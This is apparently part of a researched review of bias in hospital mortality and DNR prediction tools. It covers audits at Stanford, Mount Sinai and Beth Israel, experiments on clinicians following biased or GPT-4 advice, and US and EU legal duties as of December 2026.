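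Ahmad proposes penalising wrong orders more heavily when training the software. For example, if a wrong order counts as four times as bad as a missed one, the software should recommend an order only when it is at least 80% sure that the patient would refuse CPR. At 80%, the expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). This caution could create a racial gap if records contain less about Black patients' wishes, because fewer predictions for them may reach 80%. The software would then recommend fewer orders for Black patients even if both groups wanted the same care.

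No hospital was using such software for patients when Ahmad's paper appeared. Ahmad is developing models with data, including demographic information, from Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, Ahmad can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later says whether it was right. This method leaves out everyone who died after a DNR order, and people who survived because of CPR may be more likely to say they wanted it.

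A newer paper, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposes fine-tuning a language model on one patient's own writing. It suggests that this may be more accurate than using group averages and may respect autonomy better. This approach might not remove the influence of race, which Adam and colleagues' models could often infer from ordinary words in clinical notes. Predictions might also be worse for people with little usable writing.

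There is little evidence yet on how well a personalised predictor would work. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 people to train a prototype that would speak for them in advance care planning, and reported 86.7% agreement with its output. This is an easier test than predicting the choice of someone who can no longer speak, because the participants could see and judge the output. End-of-life preferences can also change, and did so unpredictably in about 30% of patients in a review cited by *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

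In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 relatives who had made these decisions supported the idea of predicting patients' preferences, but a common concern was that predictors could be biased against minority groups or be used as an excuse to deny expensive care.

Researchers could test chat models on DNR orders directly by writing one case in three versions, in which the patient has asked for CPR, refused it or said nothing about it. Within each version, they would change only the patient's race and gender, and they would repeat each prompt to measure how much the answers vary by chance. They would ask separately what the patient would probably want and what the doctor should do. If the patient has said nothing, a prediction that differs by race might reflect a real difference in average wishes, but once the patient has stated a choice, race gives the model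 no good reason to change its recommendation.

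## Prediction tools in hospitals and the clinicians who use them

Some American hospitals use software that estimates patients' risk of dying within a year, to remind doctors to ask seriously ill people about their wishes. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, examined two of these tools at Stanford. Stanford built the first, which runs daily on every adult in the hospital. If it estimates a risk above 25%, the patient's record shows "Recommended for Advance Care Planning" in a column that all clinicians can see. Staff trained with a conversation guide can then ask what the patient wants. The second, the End-of-Life Index from the records company Epic, also covers people who are not in hospital, and each hospital chooses its own cut-off.

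Neither tool recommends a DNR order, but the conversations they prompt can lead to one. *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups* (Ganta, Kia and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which prompts from a mortality model increased the number of these conversations. A patient whom the tool misses may never be asked about resuscitation, and would then stay full code by default.

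Most of the mortality tools that researchers have audited use coded data, not clinical notes. Epic's index has 46 inputs, including age, sex, insurance, diagnoses, drugs and blood tests. Stanford's tool has 13,189, mostly codes for tests and procedures that staff ordered during the past year. Neither uses race. Some other tools do use notes. NYU Langone Health in New York trained a language model called NYUTron on its own notes, and in 2022 tested the model's readmission predictions on live records without using the predictions to guide care.

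Coded data can carry clinicians' judgements too. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) built models to predict deaths in intensive care. One simple model used only the number of times staff had recorded each measurement in the first six hours, not the results. It predicted death about as well as SAPS-II, a standard severity score (a ranking accuracy of 0.79). Staff check unstable patients more often, so the counts help predict death. But if staff watched one group less closely than its illness warranted, a model could underestimate that group's risk.

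### Choosing what to predict

A developer has to choose a target, which is the outcome the model predicts. Suppose the target is a DNR order. Among the cardiac arrest survivors in the American registry, about 25% of White patients and 21% of Black patients had an order within 12 hours. A model trained on those orders and perfectly calibrated for each group would predict 25% and 21% on average. Calibration compares predictions with what doctors did, so it cannot show whether they should have acted differently.

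The best-known example of a badly chosen prediction target is in Obermeyer and colleagues' 2019 study of software that American health systems used to select patients with complex illnesses for extra help. The software predicted healthcare costs as a substitute for need. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. An audit that checked only whether the software predicted costs accurately would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

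Death is a better outcome to predict than cost or a DNR order, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what a patient needs or wants. But treatment affects who dies, and staff sometimes give less treatment to patients with DNR orders.

Suppose 100 White and 100 Black patients are equally ill. Each has a 30% chance of dying with full treatment and a 50% chance if staff limit treatment. Staff limit it for 40 of the White patients and 20 of the Black patients.

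| Invented example | Deaths with limited treatment | Deaths with full treatment | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 White patients | 40 × 0.5 = 20 | 60 × 0.3 = 18 | 38 |
| 100 Black patients | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 80 × 0.3 = 24 | 34 |

A model whose data distinguished the groups, even indirectly, would predict higher risk for White patients. If staff then acted on its predictions and limited treatment for 60 White patients instead of 40, there would be 42 deaths. A calibration check would not detect this self-fulfilling prophecy.

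Developers could leave patients with do-not-resuscitate orders out of the training data, but this would exclude many of the patients most likely to die. They could also include the orders as an input. This would help the model predict deaths under current practice, but not how long a patient might live with full treatment. Using the prediction only to start a conversation is safer, provided that doctors don't present it to the patient as a forecast of what full treatment could achieve.

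### The Stanford audit

Lu and colleagues tested whether the two tools found the right patients, and whether they did so equally well for different groups. Waiting to see who died would have taken a year or more, so they asked doctors the "surprise question": would you be surprised if this patient died within a year (or, in primary care, two years)? If the doctor answered "no", they counted the patient as one the tool should have flagged. The last column below gives recall, the share of these patients the tool did flag, so it is measured against doctors' expectations rather than actual deaths.

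| Setting | Tool | Patients flagged | Flagged among those whose death would not surprise the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | Epic | 30 of 338 (9%) | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| Cancer ward | Epic | 32 of 150 (21%) | 28 of 105 (27%) |
| Cancer ward | Stanford | 85 of 114 (75%) | 70 of 79 (89%) |
| General wards | Epic | 34 of 305 (11%) | 26 of 133 (20%) |
| General wards | Stanford | 85 of 225 (38%) | 68 of 99 (69%) |

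Stanford's tool found far more of these patients on the wards than Epic's did, partly because its cut-off was a 25% risk, while Epic's cut-off for ward patients was 45%. Neither tool's accuracy differed by sex.

Both tools had lower recall for Hispanic men whose race was recorded as "Other". The clearest case was Epic's index on the cancer ward, which flagged none of the 13 such men whose deaths would not have surprised their doctors. The other comparisons each included at most three such men.

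Even the result from the cancer ward is less certain than its reported confidence interval of exactly 0 to 0 implies. Lu and colleagues calculated that interval by repeatedly resampling the same 13 cases, all of them misses, so every resample gave the same result. A standard exact interval would run from 0 to about 25%, which overlaps with the interval for all patients on the ward (18% to 34%). Some patients were also readmitted and appeared more than once, so the 13 cases may come from fewer than 13 men.

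The risk scores are stronger evidence that the index treated the 17 Hispanic men in this group differently. It gave them an average risk of about 8%, compared with 23% for the whole ward, although the doctors answered "no" for similar shares of both groups. Either the index underestimated the men's risk or the doctors overestimated it. Lu and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no record of who later died.

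Doctors' expectations are a poor substitute for that record. Across 16 earlier studies, the surprise question identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who later died. Two oncologists who co-wrote the audit gave all the answers for the cancer ward, and one occasionally looked at the Stanford tool's flag before answering. If doctors and a tool both underestimated the risk to one group, their agreement would look like accuracy in the audit.

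The audit also says almost nothing about Black patients. Only three were in the cancer-ward sample for Stanford's tool.

The audits took an average of 115 person-hours in each of the three settings, over eight to ten months. In each setting that gave chocolate to the doctors asked to answer questions, arranging the gifts took about 24 hours, more than the doctors spent answering. Eight of the ten clinicians and programme leaders surveyed said that poor demographic data, which more staff time would not fix, was a barrier to doing such audits routinely.

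### Larger audits of cancer and intensive care

Ganta and colleagues trained a model on coded records from Mount Sinai in New York to predict death within 180 days, using actual deaths as the outcome. They tested it on 43,274 cancer patients. The hospital planned to use the model to prompt conversations but had not yet done so when the paper appeared.

The model correctly flagged 72% of the Black patients who died and 70% of the White patients who died. It wrongly flagged 32% of Black survivors and 28% of White survivors. The researchers had decided in advance to accept any ratio between groups from 0.80 to 1.25. Every comparison fell within that range, so they reported no evidence of racial bias. The false-alarm ratio between Black and White patients would have fallen outside a stricter range of 0.90 to 1.11.

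Under the wider range, a model would pass even if it found 70% of dying White patients and only 56% of dying Black patients. The actual gap in recall was far smaller, though. This gap matters more than the others if nobody asks the patients a model misses about their wishes.

False alarms may do more harm than Ganta and colleagues think. They consider a false alarm nearly harmless because it leads only to a conversation, but some of the Black patients whom Brown and colleagues interviewed already suspected hospitals of holding back treatment, and an unexpected talk about dying could confirm that suspicion. Ganta and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may also start to ignore a tool that is often wrong. Only 23% of the patients that the tool in their study flagged died within 180 days.

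The test may also overstate the model's accuracy. For patients who died, the researchers used data from the last 30 days of life, when signs of decline are most obvious. The model might be less accurate five months before death, and its accuracy might then differ more between groups.

Ismukhamedova and colleagues found a racial gap in calibration. They tested a research model, not one in hospital use, on 9,806 intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The model relied almost entirely on coded data, and adding early radiology reports brought no reliable improvement. Among 895 Black patients, 7.7% died in hospital within 30 days, but the model predicted about 10.1%, or about 22 more deaths than occurred. The excess was 0.4 percentage points for White patients. Differences between women and men were small.

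The model ranked Black patients by risk at least as well as it ranked White patients, so the problem was the level of its predictions. Overestimating the risk could prompt more conversations, but it could also lead a doctor to give up on treatment too early. The gap was larger than chance would usually produce in a single comparison, but it was one of 18 subgroup results, and Ismukhamedova and colleagues call the estimates exploratory.

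Missing data may also have contributed. Siddiqui and colleagues had found that, at the same hospital, a patient's race was about twice as likely to be unknown if the patient died. In the newer data, the group with "other" or unknown race had a death rate of 16.7%, well above the model's prediction. If that group included many Black patients who died, the recorded death rate for Black patients would be too low, and the model would seem to overpredict their deaths even if it did not.

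A prediction model that works well at one hospital may work less well at another. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict death in hospital within two weeks. Accuracy was similar for women and men, but models trained at community hospitals performed worse at academic ones, and changes in laboratory testing reduced accuracy for some groups of patients.

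### What clinicians do with the advice

A biased prediction affects care only if someone acts on it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether clinicians would correct for bias in a tool's advice. The researchers showed 438 clinicians and 516 members of the public eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send medical help or, if they thought the man might become violent, call the police. The researchers randomly varied whether each man was White or African American, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

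One group decided without advice. The others saw advice from a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that was either unbiased or deliberately biased towards calling the police for African American and Muslim men. Training the model on 2,000 short sentences was enough to create the bias. The advice was either an instruction ("you should call for police help") or a flag for risk of violence.

| Clinicians' advice | Odds of calling the police for African American men, relative to White men | Confidence interval |
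|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.60–1.17 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.06–2.25 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.76–1.65 |

Clinicians showed no clear racial bias without advice, but they did when given biased instructions. Members of the public responded almost identically (1.55), so clinical training did not appear to protect against the bias. The results for Muslim men were similar.

The researchers conclude that flags let people keep their own unbiased judgement. There is good evidence that clinicians followed flags less than instructions. An instruction from the biased model to call the police nearly tripled the odds that they would (2.82), while a flag from it made no clear difference (0.87). The evidence that flags reduced the effect of race is weaker, because the intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference between 1.54 for instructions and 1.12 for flags. Stanford's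 column heading, "Recommended for Advance Care Planning", is closer to an instruction than a flag, although it recommends a conversation rather than a treatment.

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested advice from GPT-4 that was not designed to be biased. Fifty American doctors watched a video of an actor describing symptoms of a possible heart problem. Half saw a White man and half saw a Black woman perform the same script. The doctors answered four questions about urgency, risk and treatment, then could change each answer after seeing GPT-4's advice.

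| Patient in the video | Correct answers before advice | Correct answers after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

With the advice, doctors' accuracy improved by about 18 percentage points for both patients. The existing gap, which unexpectedly favoured the Black woman, neither widened nor closed. An earlier study with the same videos had found bias in doctors' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them on a video call.

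For the first two questions, every doctor saw the same prepared advice, so the experiment could not test whether GPT-4 would treat the patients differently. It mainly shows that doctors were about equally willing to accept good advice for either patient. With 25 doctors in each group, it could have missed a moderate difference. It also could not separate the effects of race and sex, and each patient was played by one actor. ChatGPT's advice also changed over time, and by May 2024 it sometimes answered the first question with an urgent stress test instead of the correct choice, referral to an emergency department.

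Doctors in both experiments often followed the software's advice, whether or not it was fair. Neither experiment involved a dying patient, and doctors may resist advice about DNR orders more than advice about aspirin.

### Legal duties in December 2026

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, sex, age and some other traits in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers both software and triage flowcharts, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* lists prognosis and allocating resources among the tools' uses, so a mortality score that prompts conversations almost certainly counts.

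Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Both Stanford tools use age and sex, so they are covered. Hospitals might not have to identify a tool that reads only notes with those details removed, even though models can often infer race from the remaining words, but the general ban on discrimination would still apply. The rule sets no limit on how large a gap may be, which leaves hospitals to choose their own ranges, as Mount Sinai did.

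In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The ruling did not affect the section on decision support tools, and a Federal Register notice (2026) states that the rule's other provisions remain in force.

A later change could matter more for racial gaps. In July 2026 the federal health department, HHS (2026), announced the end of "disparate-impact liability" under its regulations for Title VI, the 1964 law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that those regulations had covered conduct with a discriminatory effect as well as a discriminatory purpose. The change took effect immediately, without public consultation. A tool that misses more Hispanic patients has a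 discriminatory effect, but usually nobody intended it. The new rule did not change the section on decision support tools, so hospitals must still look for such problems. It is unclear whether HHS would now penalise a hospital for an unintended racial gap.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts more of the burden on developers. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs independent assessment, which probably includes mortality scores that guide treatment. Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. They must also design the systems so that users can oversee them and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, which Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues found in clinicians. These duties do not yet apply to hospitals' mortality scores. The original Act applied them to medical devices from August 2027, and in November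 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.
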